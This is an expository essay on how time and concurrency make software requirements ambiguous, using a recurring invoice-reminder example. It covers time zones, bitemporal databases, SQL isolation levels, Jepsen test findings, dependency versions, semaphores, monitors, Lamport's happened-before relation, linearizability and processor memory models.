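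None of the three forms specifies whether the patient should come at 10:00 local time or at 18:00 UTC. Sharma and Bormann explicitly exclude future local times whose zone rules may change, and local times that have no zone. For a future local time with a zone, a program can store the local time and the zone's name without an offset.

RFC 9557 also changed the meaning of Z, which can end a timestamp in place of an offset, as in `2026-12-15T18:00:00Z`. Under the original RFC 3339, Z implied that UTC was the preferred reference for the event. Many programmers instead used it when they knew the time in UTC but not the local offset, and RFC 9557 adopted that meaning.

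The name `America/Vancouver` comes from the tz database, a public collection of the world's time zone rules. It refers to whatever rules are current when a program interprets it, but computers use their own copies of the database, and IANA publishes new versions irregularly, typically every few months. Two computers with different versions can therefore convert the same local time in Vancouver to different instants.

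Programming languages can keep the different concepts apart with types. Java does this in java.time, and JavaScript in a newer library called Temporal:

| Concept | Type in java.time | In Temporal |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | `Instant` | `Temporal.Instant` |
| Local date and time | `LocalDateTime` | `Temporal.PlainDateTime` |
| Offset | `ZoneOffset` | text such as `"-05:00"` |
| Time zone | `ZoneId` | text such as `"America/New_York"` |
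| Date and time in a zone | `ZonedDateTime` | `Temporal.ZonedDateTime` |
| Duration | `Duration` for hours and seconds, `Period` for days, months and years | `Temporal.Duration` |

Temporal replaces JavaScript's `Date`, which dates from 1995. The committee in charge of the language approved it in March 2026 after nine years of work, according to Igalia's *Temporal Reaches Stage 4* (2026). With Temporal, the programmer has to choose between a day and 24 hours:

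```
const start = Temporal.ZonedDateTime.from(
  "2026-03-07T09:00[America/New_York]");
start.add({ hours: 24 });   // 10:00 on 8 March
start.add({ days: 1 });     // 09:00 on 8 March
```

Both libraries still make some choices by default. They turn 02:30 on 8 March into 03:30, take the earlier of the two 01:30s on 1 November, and give the last day of February as one month after 31 January. These rules are definite, so the program isn't ambiguous, but the requester may have wanted something else. Temporal can report an error in all three cases if the programmer asks for one. A Java programmer can also satisfy the type checker by supplying the computer's own time zone, but then the moment meant by "nine o'clock" depends on where the company keeps its server.

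### Date and time bugs in real programs

Several expensive failures involved dates. Cui and colleagues mention a bug at the US patent office that appears to have given more than 27,000 patents the wrong expiry date. Code that mishandled 29 February caused a worldwide outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud service in 2012, and another leap-day bug stopped fuel pumps in New Zealand in 2024.

Tiwari, Chen, Joukov and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary cases in *It's About Time*, which examines 151 date and time bugs, with their fixes, from open-source Python projects. They sorted the bugs by the concept involved, such as time zones or leap years, the operation that went wrong, and the underlying cause.

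Time zones were the largest source of bugs. In most cases, the program constructed a date or time value incorrectly, for example by leaving out information it needed later. The bugs often arose because developers misunderstood how a library behaves by default or in unusual cases. Most lay within a single function, and developers could fix them by changing a few lines.

The last finding suggests that noticing the problem is harder than solving it. A programmer who doesn't know that a library has a default can't realise that the default may be wrong, much as a reader doesn't question the only meaning that comes to mind. But the sample contains only bugs that somebody found and fixed. A fault that appears for one hour a year may go unreported, so rare cases are probably more common in real programs than in the sample. The results also may not apply to Java, because Python puts several of the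 concepts in the table above into one class.

### Nine o'clock for every customer

A reminder is for the customer, so it makes sense to use the customer's clock. The manager's "every morning at nine" could become:

> On every calendar day, the reminder system shall send each customer's reminder at 09:00 in the time zone set in the customer's account. If the account has no time zone, the system shall use Europe/Madrid.

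The program should store the name of a time zone, such as `America/New_York`, and use the zone's current rules before each mailing to calculate exactly when to send it. A stored offset of -05:00 would be correct only in winter. Clocks usually change at night, so the specification hardly needs a rule for days when nine o'clock doesn't occur. One rare exception was 30 December 2011, which Samoa skipped when it moved across the International Date Line.

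The second sentence covers customers whose time zone the company doesn't know. Offsets run from UTC-12 to UTC+14, so a time without a zone could be any instant in a 26-hour span, as Willison notes in *Handling Timezones in Python*. No single mailing can reach all these customers in the morning, so the manager has to accept some error or leave them out. Using Madrid time is simple, and an email that arrives at three in the morning bothers a customer less than a phone call would.

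A billing address allows a better guess at the customer's time zone. Spain has only two, an hour apart, so a wrong guess there does little harm. If the company knows only that a customer lives in the mainland United States, it can send the email at 11:00 New York time, when it is 08:00 in Los Angeles. This is worth the extra work only if the company has many such customers.

The manager should also decide what happens if the system is down at nine. "Every morning" suggests that a reminder at eleven would still be acceptable, while one at four in the afternoon might not be. The manager could add, "If the system cannot send a reminder at 09:00, it shall send it as soon as possible before 12:00 in the same time zone, or not at all that day."

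If the manager also limits emails to one per day, "day" should mean a date in the customer's time zone. Even then, a customer who gets a reminder at 9 a.m. on 1 June in Tokyo and then switches the account to New York reaches 9 a.m. on 1 June again 13 hours later. To prevent a second email, the program has to record the local date of the first one as well as its instant.

Choosing the customer's clock leaves six of the request's twelve readings and makes the meaning of "overdue" more important. If the company copies its invoices at midnight in Madrid, the copy is nine hours old when customers in Madrid get their reminders at nine, but usually fifteen hours old when customers in New York get theirs. Customers in New York therefore usually have six more hours in which they can pay and still get a reminder.

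## Which version of the data a requirement refers to

The phrase "customers who have an overdue invoice" describes a list that changes whenever somebody pays, so it has no definite contents until someone names a moment. Suppose a customer in Madrid has an invoice that has been overdue since 2 July 2026. On 6 July the customer pays at 08:59. The bank takes a few minutes to report the payment, and the company's database records it at 09:05. Whether the customer gets a reminder depends on what the program reads and when:

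| The program reads | The data show | The customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| the nightly copy, made at 00:00 | unpaid | a reminder |
| the live records at 09:00 | unpaid | a reminder |
| the live records at 09:06 | paid | nothing |

The third case can arise even if the program starts exactly at nine, because a long mailing can take several minutes. A program that looks up customers in alphabetical order might reach Abad at 09:00 and Zubiri at 09:06. If both paid at 08:59, only Abad gets a reminder.

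Reading the live records at 09:00 instead of the copy doesn't help this customer, because the invoice had already been paid but the payment wasn't yet in the database.

### When a fact was true and when the database recorded it

Valid time is the period during which a fact is true in the world. Transaction time is the period during which the database has the fact on record. The payment's valid time starts at 08:59 and its transaction time at 09:05. The entry at 09:05 is a backdated correction, because it also changes what the database shows for the previous six minutes. A table that keeps both kinds of time needs three rows for this invoice:

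| Row | Status | True from | True until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unpaid | 1 June, 00:00 | no end | 1 June, 00:00 | 6 July, 09:05 |
| 2 | unpaid | 1 June, 00:00 | 6 July, 08:59 | 6 July, 09:05 | no end |
| 3 | paid | 6 July, 08:59 | no end | 6 July, 09:05 | no end |

The table had only row 1 until 09:05, when the correction marked that row as superseded and added the other two. It deleted nothing, so the company can still look up what the table showed at 09:00.

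SQL, the standard language for querying databases, gained features for both kinds of time in its 2011 edition. To use them, a programmer declares a PERIOD on a table, as Illuminated Computing's *Survey of SQL:2011 Temporal Features* (2019) explains. This query asks for the status at 09:00, according to the records at 09:00:

```
SELECT status
FROM invoices
  FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2026-07-06 09:00:00'
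WHERE id = 12
  AND true_from  <= TIMESTAMP '2026-07-06 09:00:00'
  AND true_until >  TIMESTAMP '2026-07-06 09:00:00';
```

The `AS OF` line sets the transaction time. SQL:2011 has no such clause for valid time, so the last two lines set it with ordinary comparisons. The query finds row 1 and returns "unpaid". Without the `AS OF` line, it uses the current records, finds row 3 and returns "paid". If $s(v, r)$ is the status at time $v$ according to the records at time $r$, then

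$$s(09{:}00,\ 09{:}00) = \text{unpaid}, \qquad s(09{:}00,\ 09{:}05) = \text{paid}.$$

A late fee should depend on the second answer, since the customer had paid. Someone checking whether the reminder program worked properly needs the first. Not every database can run the query as written. In 2019, all the major systems that Illuminated Computing surveyed had some of these features, but none had all of them.

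A program running at 09:00 can't use a payment record that reaches the database at 09:05, even if the customer paid before 09:00. No program can therefore meet the requirement "Never send a reminder to a customer who has paid" unless every payment reaches the database instantly. The manager can instead require the program to use the newest records available, and add a line to the email asking customers who have just paid to ignore it.

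### The isolation levels of SQL-92

A database has a similar problem when one program reads several rows while another changes them. Programmers control this by grouping reads and writes into transactions. A transaction ends with either a commit, which makes its changes permanent, or a rollback, which undoes them. Databases run many transactions at once for speed, and an isolation level limits how far they can affect one another.

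The 1992 SQL standard, SQL-92, defines its isolation levels mainly by three unwanted phenomena. In a dirty read, a transaction reads a change that another hasn't committed. In a non-repeatable read, a transaction rereads a row and finds that another has changed or deleted it. In a phantom, a transaction repeats a search and finds new rows.

| Level | Phenomena it forbids |
|---|---|
| READ UNCOMMITTED | none |
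| READ COMMITTED | dirty reads |
| REPEATABLE READ | dirty reads and non-repeatable reads |
| SERIALIZABLE | all three |

The standard describes each phenomenon in English. In its description of a dirty read, transaction T1 changes a row and T2 reads it before T1 commits. It adds that if T1 then rolls back, T2 will have read a row "that was never committed". The rollback clause could be part of the definition, or it could only explain why dirty reads are harmful.

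Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, set out both readings in symbols. Let $w_1[x]$ mean that T1 writes $x$, $r_2[x]$ that T2 reads it, $a_1$ that T1 rolls back and $c_2$ that T2 commits. The strict reading forbids only

$$w_1[x] \dots r_2[x] \dots (a_1 \text{ and } c_2, \text{ in either order}).$$

The broad reading forbids $w_1[x] \dots r_2[x]$ whenever the read comes before T1 has finished, however the two transactions end.

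The difference shows up in a bank transfer. Accounts $x$ and $y$ hold 50 each, and T1 moves 40 from $x$ to $y$ while T2 adds up the balances:

| Step | T1, the transfer | T2, the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads $x = 50$ | |
| 2 | writes $x = 10$ | |
| 3 | | reads $x = 10$ |
| 4 | | reads $y = 50$ and commits |
| 5 | reads $y = 50$ | |
| 6 | writes $y = 90$ and commits | |

The accounts total 100 before and after the transfer, but the report shows 60. Under the strict reading there was no dirty read, because T1 committed. T2 also never read a row twice or repeated a search, so the strict readings of all three phenomena allow this history. The broad reading forbids it at step 3.

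Non-repeatable reads have the same ambiguity. The report can read $x = 50$ before the transfer starts and $y = 90$ after it commits, which gives a total of 140. The report has used only committed data and hasn't read any row twice, so REPEATABLE READ allows this under the strict interpretation.

Berenson and colleagues conclude that the broad readings of the standard must be the intended ones. This is plausible, since the strict one lets a level named READ COMMITTED return uncommitted data. But even the broad readings leave the table incomplete, because they let two transactions overwrite each other's uncommitted changes. If T1 sets both $x$ and $y$ to 1 while T2 sets both to 2, the result can be $x = 2$ and $y = 1$, which neither transaction would produce on its own.

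The standard also requires SERIALIZABLE to provide what is "commonly known as fully serializable execution", meaning that the result must match that of running the transactions one at a time in some order. Berenson and colleagues note that the table is much more prominent than this requirement, so many people think avoiding the three phenomena is enough.

### Definitions that use graphs

The broad reading of a dirty read also forbids harmless histories. If T2 reads a change that T1 hasn't committed, and both then commit without reading or writing anything else, the result is the same as running T1 first and T2 second. Databases that use locks, which make one transaction wait for another, don't produce this history. Other designs can, and there is no good reason for a standard meant to cover every design to exclude it.

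Adya (1999), in *Weak Consistency*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, replaced the three phenomena with conditions on a graph. Every committed transaction is a point in the graph. An arrow from A to B means that A has to come before B in any order that explains the results. There are three kinds of arrow:

- write-write, if B overwrites something that A wrote
- write-read, if B reads something that A wrote
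- read-write, if B overwrites something that A read

In the history with a total of 60, the report read the transfer's new value of $x$, which gives a write-read arrow from T1 to T2. The transfer then overwrote the value of $y$ that the report had read, which gives a read-write arrow from T2 to T1. The two arrows form a cycle. Each transaction would have to come before the other, so no serial order is possible. A serializable history is one whose graph has no such cycle.

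Each level forbids certain kinds of cycle, as Alvaro and Kingsbury (2023), in *MySQL 8.0.34*, a report from the database-testing project Jepsen, summarize:

| Adya's level | Corresponds to | Forbids cycles made of |
|---|---|---|
| PL-1 | READ UNCOMMITTED | write-write arrows |
| PL-2 | READ COMMITTED | write-write and write-read arrows |
| PL-2.99 | REPEATABLE READ | all three kinds, except those that depend on a search |
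| PL-3 | SERIALIZABLE | all three kinds |

At PL-2 and above, a transaction also can't commit if it has read a value that another transaction wrote and then either rolled back or replaced before committing.

Under these rules, PL-2.99 and PL-3 forbid the total of 60, while PL-2 allows it because the cycle includes a read-write arrow. PL-2 corresponds to READ COMMITTED, and the broad reading wouldn't have protected the total at that level either. If the report reads $y = 50$ before the transfer and $x = 10$ after it has committed, the total is still 60, and there has been no dirty read under any interpretation of the term.

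Adya, Liskov and O'Neil, in *A New Basis for an SQL Isolation Level Standard*, proposed these definitions for the SQL standard, which didn't adopt them. According to Alvaro and Kingsbury, the standard's 2023 edition still has the ambiguous wording.

Formal definitions can contain mistakes too, but software can help find them. *Reasoning about Transactional Isolation Levels with Isolde* (Barros, Cunha and colleagues, 2026) presents Isolde, a tool that takes two definitions and searches for a history that one allows and the other forbids. This is like looking for an input on which two readings of a requirement give different results. Isolde found a mistake in a definition used by Plume, a program that checks whether databases provide the isolation they should. Isolde searches only histories up to a chosen size, so two definitions may still differ even when it finds no difference.

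### Snapshot isolation and write skew

A snapshot is the state of the data at one moment. Under snapshot isolation, a level that SQL-92 doesn't include, each transaction reads from a snapshot taken when it starts, plus its own changes. Other transactions can't see those changes until it commits. A transaction has to roll back if it changed a row that another transaction has changed and committed since the snapshot. In the bank example, the report would read 50 and 50 even in the middle of the transfer, and get the correct total of 100.

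Snapshot isolation avoids all three phenomena in their strict readings, so by the SQL-92 table alone it would count as SERIALIZABLE. It still isn't serializable, because it allows write skew, in which two transactions each rely on a row that the other is changing.

Suppose a hospital requires at least one doctor to be on call, and doctors Ruiz and Chen both are. Let $a$ be 1 when Ruiz is on call and 0 when he or she isn't, and let $b$ be the same for Chen, so the rule is $a + b \ge 1$. Both doctors ask to leave at the same moment. Each request runs as a transaction that checks its own snapshot of the data and, if $a + b = 2$, sets that doctor's number to 0. Both snapshots show $a + b = 2$. Ruiz's transaction changes only $a$ and Chen's changes only $b$, so neither has to roll back. Both commit, which leaves $a + b = 0$ and nobody on call.

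If the transactions had run one after the other, the second would have found only one doctor on call and rejected the change. Each transaction read the number that the other overwrote, so Adya's graph has a read-write arrow in each direction. The two arrows form a cycle, which PL-3 forbids.

MySQL's REPEATABLE READ level allows the same kind of cycle, and Alvaro and Kingsbury found 214 of them in a 40-second test. They note that the SQL standard might permit this, because a non-repeatable read involves reading the same row twice and these transactions read each row only once. Before version 9.1, PostgreSQL's documentation described its transactions as serializable, but Jepsen notes that the database provided snapshot isolation, so a hospital that relied on the documentation could have ended up with no doctor on call.

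The reminder program doesn't need a single snapshot of all its customers. A report that adds up debts does, because its total can be wrong if the rows come from different moments. But whether one customer should get a reminder doesn't depend on another customer's invoices, so it is better to use the newest record for each. The manager could write:

> Immediately before sending a reminder, the reminder system shall check the live invoice records. It shall not send the reminder if they show that the customer has paid.

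Zubiri may then not get a reminder that Abad gets, but using one snapshot for both would only have sent Zubiri an unnecessary email as well. Choosing the customer's time zone and the live records leaves three of the original twelve readings, which differ only in what "twice" means.

### Databases that don't match their documentation

A specification can name the right isolation level and still fail if the database doesn't provide it. MariaDB Galera Cluster keeps copies of a database on several computers. Its documentation describes its isolation as "between Serializable and Repeatable Read". Kingsbury found that statement only under the heading "Transaction size", on a page of tips about converting to Galera (*MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, 2026).

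The phrase is ambiguous because "Repeatable Read" means different things in different databases. In PostgreSQL it means snapshot isolation, which is neither stronger nor weaker than Adya's PL-2.99. Galera provided neither snapshot isolation nor PL-2.99. In one test without any faults, a transaction read a list, found it empty and added 3. Later reads showed a list starting with 6 and then 3, so another transaction had added the 6 between the first transaction's read and its write.

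Both levels forbid this, because it can destroy data. Suppose two programs read a balance of 100. One adds 20 and saves 120, then the other adds 30 to the 100 it read and saves 130. The balance should be 150, but the second save overwrote the first program's change, an error called a lost update. MariaDB hadn't fixed the problem when Kingsbury published the report in March 2026.

ParticleDB, a new database for AI applications, had vaguer documentation. It described the default setting as "safe under concurrency". Kingsbury (2026) writes in *ParticleDB 1.1.4* that this phrase suggests the setting might be serializable without saying so. A user can't tell whether a database breaks a promise that vague. The strongest setting was easier to judge because it was called `serializable`, and it failed that standard by allowing lost updates. Orkes, which makes ParticleDB and paid for the tests, says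 a later version fixes all the remaining problems in the report.

Another departure affects what "the data at 09:00" means. In *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL 17.4*, Kingsbury (2025) tested a service that runs PostgreSQL with a main database and additional copies for reading. The service violated snapshot isolation, the strongest isolation level available on both the main database and the copies. For example, suppose two customers pay their invoices at almost the same time. One program could read only the first payment from the main database while another reads only the second from a copy, so that no single order of payments fits both results.

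AWS, Amazon's cloud company, confirmed the finding in *Understanding transaction visibility in PostgreSQL clusters with read replicas*. It added that ordinary PostgreSQL with such copies behaves the same way, and that PostgreSQL's developers had discussed the problem since at least 2013. AWS says the problem rarely causes errors in practice, which is believable for reminders. But if two programs must agree on who has paid, the specification should both name a time and require them to read from the same database.

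### What "use the latest version" leaves open

Programs also depend on libraries, collections of code that other people wrote and continue to change. The requirement "Use the latest version of the mail library" is unclear about time, just as "overdue" is. It could mean the latest version when the programmer writes the code, when somebody installs the program, or each time the program starts. It also doesn't specify whether test releases count.

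Suppose an imaginary mail library is at version 2.3.0 on 1 July. Version 2.4.0 appears on 15 July and version 3.0.0 on 20 July. Someone who installs the reminder program on two dates gets these versions:

| Instruction | Installed on 1 July | Installed on 1 August |
|---|---|---|
| the latest version | 2.3.0 | 3.0.0 |
| the latest version 2 | 2.3.0 | 2.4.0 |
| version 2.3.0 | 2.3.0 | 2.3.0 |

By a common convention, developers change the first number of a library's version when an update may break existing programs, and the second when it only adds features. "The latest version 2" should therefore be safe, provided the developers recognize every change that could break a program.

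Even specifying exactly version 2.3.0 of the mail library does not fully determine how the program behaves. The mail library may use another library to check addresses, and accept any recent version of it. If a new version of that library starts rejecting addresses with a plus sign, some customers will stop getting reminders even though nobody has changed the reminder program or the mail library.

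A lock file closes this gap. It lists the exact version of every library that the installation tool chose, including the libraries that other libraries use. It usually also has a checksum for each, a short code calculated from the library's contents that reveals any alteration:

```
mail-sender       2.3.0    checksum 9f2c...
address-checker   1.8.4    checksum 41d0...
```

If the installation tool follows the lock file, everyone who installs the program gets the same library code. They also get the same faults, including security holes that newer versions have fixed, so the specification should state who updates the file and how often. A typical lock file doesn't specify the version of the operating system or its time zone rules.

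A requirement can also depend on the version of a service that runs on another company's computers. Suppose a program emails reminders to customers through such a service, and its specification forbids emailing anyone twice. In version 1 of the service's interface, the reply "sent" means that the customer's mail server has accepted the email. In version 2, it means only that the email has joined a queue. With version 2, a program written for version 1 would record reminders as sent even though they might never arrive, and the ban on emailing anyone twice could stop it from trying again. If the service lets programs choose a version, the specification should name one.

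## Concurrency: what happens when things run at once

Suppose the company runs two copies of the reminder program, on servers A and B, so that customers get their emails even if one server fails. For each overdue invoice, the specification says to check the log for an email about it, send one if there is none, and then record it. A single copy that follows these steps sends one email per invoice. With two copies, B may check the log for invoice 12 after A has checked it but before A has recorded anything, so both find no email and the customer gets two.

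Prose has to put steps in some order, and readers easily take that order for the only one. Even a short phrase can gain a second meaning when processes (running programs) overlap. Dijkstra gives an example in *Cooperating sequential processes* (1965). Suppose `b` is a list of numbers and `turn` is a position in it. To find "the value of b[turn]", a computer looks up `turn`, gets 5, say, and then looks up entry 5. By then another process may have changed `turn` to 6, so the phrase could mean the entry at the position just looked up (5) or at the current position (6). When a process runs alone, these positions are always the same.

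### Two additions, six orders

Dijkstra also gives an example of a lost update, like the one to the bank balance in the previous section. A counter stands at 6, and processes A and B each read it, add 1 and write back the result. Each process must read before it writes, which leaves six possible orders, or interleavings:

| Order of steps | Final value |
|---|---|
| A reads 6, A writes 7, B reads 7, B writes 8 | 8 |
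| B reads 6, B writes 7, A reads 7, A writes 8 | 8 |
| A reads 6, B reads 6, A writes 7, B writes 7 | 7 |
| A reads 6, B reads 6, B writes 7, A writes 7 | 7 |
| B reads 6, A reads 6, A writes 7, B writes 7 | 7 |
| B reads 6, A reads 6, B writes 7, A writes 7 | 7 |

The counter reaches 8 only if one process finishes before the other starts. Programmers call this kind of fault, where the result depends on timing, a race condition.

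It doesn't follow that two runs in three go wrong. The steps take so little time that the processes may hardly ever collide, so a test can pass thousands of times without revealing the fault. Checking every order by hand is hopeless for anything longer. Two processes with $n$ steps each have

$$\frac{(2n)!}{n!\,n!}$$

interleavings, which is 6 for two steps and 184,756 for ten. Dijkstra refused to assume anything about the relative speeds of processes, because a program that works only at certain speeds may fail when somebody installs a faster printer.

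### Semaphores

The processes need to take turns in what Dijkstra calls their critical sections, the parts that must not overlap. This is hard to arrange with ordinary variables. Suppose each process raises a flag while it is in its critical section. If each checks the other's flag before raising its own, both can find the other's flag down and enter together. If each raises its own flag before checking, they can't enter together, but both may raise their flags at once and wait for each other forever. The Dutch mathematician Dekker found a correct solution for two processes. Dijkstra extended the idea to any number of processes, but he called the resulting program "a tremendous mystification".

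His semaphores settle who may enter in a much simpler way. A semaphore is a whole number, never negative, that processes can change only through two operations:

- V(s) adds 1 to s.
- P(s) subtracts 1 from s as soon as the result would not be negative.

Both operations are atomic, meaning that other processes can observe them only as one indivisible step. In P, this step includes the decision that the time has come to subtract. If s is 0, P waits until another process performs V. To protect the counter, a programmer can use a semaphore called `free` that starts at 1:

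```
P(free)
counter := counter + 1
V(free)
```

This leaves only the two orders that give 8. If `free` started at 3, up to three processes could enter at once. Dijkstra leaves open which waiting process goes next, so a requester who wants first-come, first-served order has to specify it.

Semaphores can also cause a deadlock, in which processes wait for each other forever. Suppose the reminder program adds emails to a queue and a separate mailer process takes them out. One semaphore, `queued`, counts the emails in the queue, and another, `free`, lets only one process use the queue at a time. The mailer performs P(queued) and then P(free). If a programmer swaps these two lines, the mailer can take control of an empty queue and wait for an email that the reminder program can't add, because the mailer never releases the queue.

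The faulty version meets the requirement "Only one process may use the queue at a time", but so does a program that never touches the queue. The specification therefore also has to require that every email in the queue eventually leaves it.

### Monitors and messages

Only the programmer's intention connects `free` with `counter`. Someone who adds a line elsewhere that changes the counter without performing P will get no error message. Hoare (1974), in *Monitors*, ties the lock to the data it protects. A monitor consists of some data and the procedures that work on them. Only one program at a time can be inside any of these procedures, and code outside the monitor can't reach the data, which a compiler can check. The `SentLog` type, which records emails and checks for them, could become a monitor:

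```
monitor SentLog:
    emailed: set of invoices, initially empty
    procedure contains(i):  return whether i is in emailed
    procedure record(i):    add i to emailed
```

If servers A and B share this log, they can still send two emails about invoice 12. Both call `contains(12)`, both get the answer "no", and both send an email and then call `record(12)`. Each call is atomic, but the pair of calls is not. There are again six interleavings, and four of them produce a duplicate. The programmer has to decide which steps belong together, and here they are checking and recording:

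```
    procedure claim(i):
        if i is in emailed, return false
        add i to emailed
        return true
```

Only the server that gets `true` sends the email. Hoare's notation doesn't determine this choice, because the choice depends on what the company wants to prevent. Hoare also leaves it to the programmer to avoid deadlock.

Processes can avoid shared data altogether by sending each other messages, but then the word "send" needs a definition. "The reminder program sends the number 12 to the mailer and goes on to invoice 13" doesn't specify whether the mailer must have received the number first. Hoare (1978), in *Communicating Sequential Processes*, a paper that introduced the notation known as CSP, settles when two processes meet. One names a destination with an exclamation mark, and the other names a source with a question mark:

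```
in the reminder process:   mailer!12
in the mailer process:     reminder?i
```

The two commands happen simultaneously and set `i` to 12. Whichever process is ready first waits for the other. When `mailer!12` finishes, the mailer has the number but may not have sent an email. If the number went into a queue instead, the reminder process could continue while the mailer was busy, but a crash might destroy the queue before the mailer read the number.

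CSP processes can deadlock too. If each tries to send to the other before receiving, both wait for ever.

### "Before" without a shared clock

A natural requirement for an airline booking system is to grant any seat request made before the flight is full. Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* uses this example to show that "before" needs a definition when the events happen on different computers. The computers' clocks never agree exactly, and a computer can't react to an event elsewhere until a message about it arrives.

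His definition, published in 1978, uses no clocks. The relation $a \to b$, "$a$ happened before $b$", is the smallest one that satisfies three rules:

1. If $a$ and $b$ are events in the same process and $a$ comes first, then $a \to b$.
2. If $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt, then $a \to b$.
3. If $a \to b$ and $b \to c$, then $a \to c$.

Two different events are concurrent if neither $a \to b$ nor $b \to a$ holds. Neither can then have affected the other.

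Suppose a customer pays at 08:59 and the bank's message reaches the company at 09:05. If the company sends a reminder at 09:06, the payment happened before the reminder under Lamport's relation, because a chain of events links them through the bank's message and its arrival. If the company sends the reminder at 09:00, no chain links the two, so they are concurrent even though the payment has the earlier clock time. A program can always obey the rule "Do not send a reminder if the customer paid before it" if "before" refers to Lamport's relation, but not if it refers to clock time.

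Lamport also shows how computers can number events so they all agree on a single order. If $a \to b$, then $a$ gets the lower number, but the order of concurrent events is arbitrary and may not match what people expect. Suppose someone makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a request on another. The system may put the friend's request first, because the call was not one of its messages. To prevent this, the caller can tell the friend the number of the first request, so the second gets a higher one, or the system can use sufficiently accurate physical clocks.

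### When an operation takes effect

A monitor makes callers wait for each other. Other designs let operations on the same data overlap for speed, so they need a rule for which results are acceptable. In *Linearizability* (1990), Herlihy and Wing proposed the rule that each operation must appear to take effect instantaneously at some moment between its start and finish.

Suppose process A adds $x$ to a queue that returns the oldest item first, and process B adds $y$. If the two operations overlap, either item may come out first, but if A finishes before B starts, $x$ must come out first. The item $y$ cannot come out twice in either case.

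For the exact definition, let a history $H$ be a list of the starts and finishes of operations in the order they occurred, and write $e <_H f$ if operation $e$ finished before $f$ started. $H$ is linearizable if it is possible to add finishes for some, all or none of its unfinished operations, drop any that remain unfinished, and find a history $S$ that meets two conditions. In $S$, operations run one at a time, according to the ordinary specification of the queue or log, and every process makes the same calls and gets the same results. $S$ also keeps the order of operations that didn't overlap:

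$$<_H\ \subseteq\ <_S.$$

This formula, as published, is missing a prime, as Sela, Herlihy and Petrank (2021) point out in *Linearizability*. The prime distinguishes $H'$, the history with the added finishes, from $H$, and omitting it affects operations that never finished. Suppose server A checks the log for an email about invoice 12 and gets the answer yes. Server B starts to record that email only afterwards, and crashes before finishing. B's operation has no finish in $H$, so the printed formula doesn't put it after A's check. The history therefore counts as linearizable, although A's answer depended on an operation that hadn't started yet. Replacing $<_H$ with $<_{H'}$ corrects the formula, and the history no longer counts as linearizable.

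Most readers of the original paper would not have built such a log, because the prose beside the faulty formula correctly requires an operation to take effect after it starts.

### What x86 processors may do

Dijkstra's flags and the table of six orders assume that reads and writes reach a single memory one at a time, with each process's own steps in sequence. This property is called sequential consistency, and modern processors don't provide it. In this program, `x` and `y` both start at 0:

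| Processor 0 | Processor 1 |
|---|---|
| x = 1 | y = 1 |
| read y | read x |

In every interleaving, the later of the two reads comes after both writes, so at least one read returns 1. But Sewell, Sarkar and colleagues explain in *x86-TSO* (2010) that both reads can return 0 on x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make. Each processor puts its writes in a buffer and carries on while they wait to reach memory, so both processors can read before either write arrives.

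If `x` and `y` are Dijkstra's flags, both processes raise their own flag, find the other's down and enter their critical sections at the same time. His proof that raising the flag before checking the other's prevents this is valid only for the kind of memory he assumed.

Programmers can avoid such faults only if they know which values a read may return. A memory model sets these rules, and Intel and AMD wrote theirs in prose. Intel's had no examples until 2007. In 1999, Linux developers exchanged 119 messages about whether they could safely speed up the release of a lock, and they seem to have settled the matter only with help from Intel's staff.

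In August 2007, Intel published eight principles of memory ordering, with ten examples. One principle required memory ordering to obey "causality", which Intel didn't define. Sewell and colleagues translated the principles into a formal model. This made them precise but preserved an error, because both the principles and the model forbid a result that real Intel processors produce.

Intel's revision of November 2008 allowed that result but left another unclear. Suppose processor 0 writes 1 to `x` and then reads `x`, while processor 1 writes 2 to `x` and then reads `x`. If processor 0 reads 2 and processor 1 reads 1, each has seen the other's write as the later one. The new text required a consistent order of writes only for "processors other than those performing the stores", and this program has no others, so the text appears to allow the result. The researchers never observed it, and they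 presume that Intel didn't mean to allow it.

Their replacement, x86-TSO, describes an imaginary machine with one shared memory, one lock and a separate buffer for each stream of instructions:

- A write goes into the stream's own buffer.
- A read takes the newest value for that variable in the stream's own buffer or, if there is none, the value in memory.
- The oldest write in a buffer can move to memory at any time, unless another stream holds the lock.
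- An instruction called MFENCE waits until the stream's own buffer is empty.
- An instruction marked LOCK holds the lock while it runs and empties the buffer before releasing it. Other streams can't read in the meantime.

Under these rules, processor 0 can read 2 from `x` only if its own 1 has left its buffer and the 2 reached memory later. Processor 1 can read 1 only if the 1 reached memory after the 2, so the two results can't occur together. In the program where both reads can return zero, an MFENCE between each processor's write and its read prevents that result.

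The rules also explain why even a single instruction can lose an update. The x86 instruction INC adds 1 to a number in memory, but it reads and writes in separate steps. Two processors running it on the same number at the same time can therefore lose an addition, unless the programmer adds the LOCK prefix.

Testing alone could not have replaced such a model, because one permitted result appeared only 4 times in 3.2 billion runs. The model was consistent with every test the researchers tried, but the researchers don't speak for Intel or AMD, and a future processor might behave differently.

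### Java's first memory model

Programming languages need memory models too, because a compiler may rearrange steps to make a program faster. In Manson and Pugh, in *The Java Memory Model and Simulator*, the program that can read two zeros reappears in Java, where a compiler can cause the same result by swapping the two lines of a thread. (A thread is a process that shares memory with others in the same program.)

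The original Java specification set out its memory model in prose. In this program, all the variables start at 0:

| Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
|---|---|
| a = x | b = y |
| y = 1 | x = 1 |

For `a` and `b` both to end up as 1, each thread would have to read a value that the other writes only after doing its own read. Gontmakher and Schuster stated in a paper that Java forbade this. Pugh's *The Java Memory Model is Fatally Flawed* shows that they had overlooked a rule elsewhere in the chapter. The rule made the result legal by allowing "prescient stores", in which the computer stores a value before the point where the program assigns it.

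Guy Steele, who helped write the specification, didn't realise that it prohibited common compiler optimisations, and it took several days of discussion to convince him. Most Java systems broke the rule. A preliminary study suggested that obeying it would make some calculation-heavy programs 20% to 45% slower. Pugh concluded that adding more rules to the specification would only make it harder to understand, and called for a completely new description.

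Java 5 replaced the model in 2004. *The Java Memory Model*, by Manson, Pugh and Adve, defines the new model's main terms using a version of Lamport's relation. One action happens before another if it comes earlier in the same thread, if it releases a lock that the other later acquires, or if it writes a variable marked `volatile` that the other later reads. It also happens before the other if a chain of such steps links them. Two accesses to the same variable form a data race if they come from different threads, at least one is a write, and neither happens before the other.

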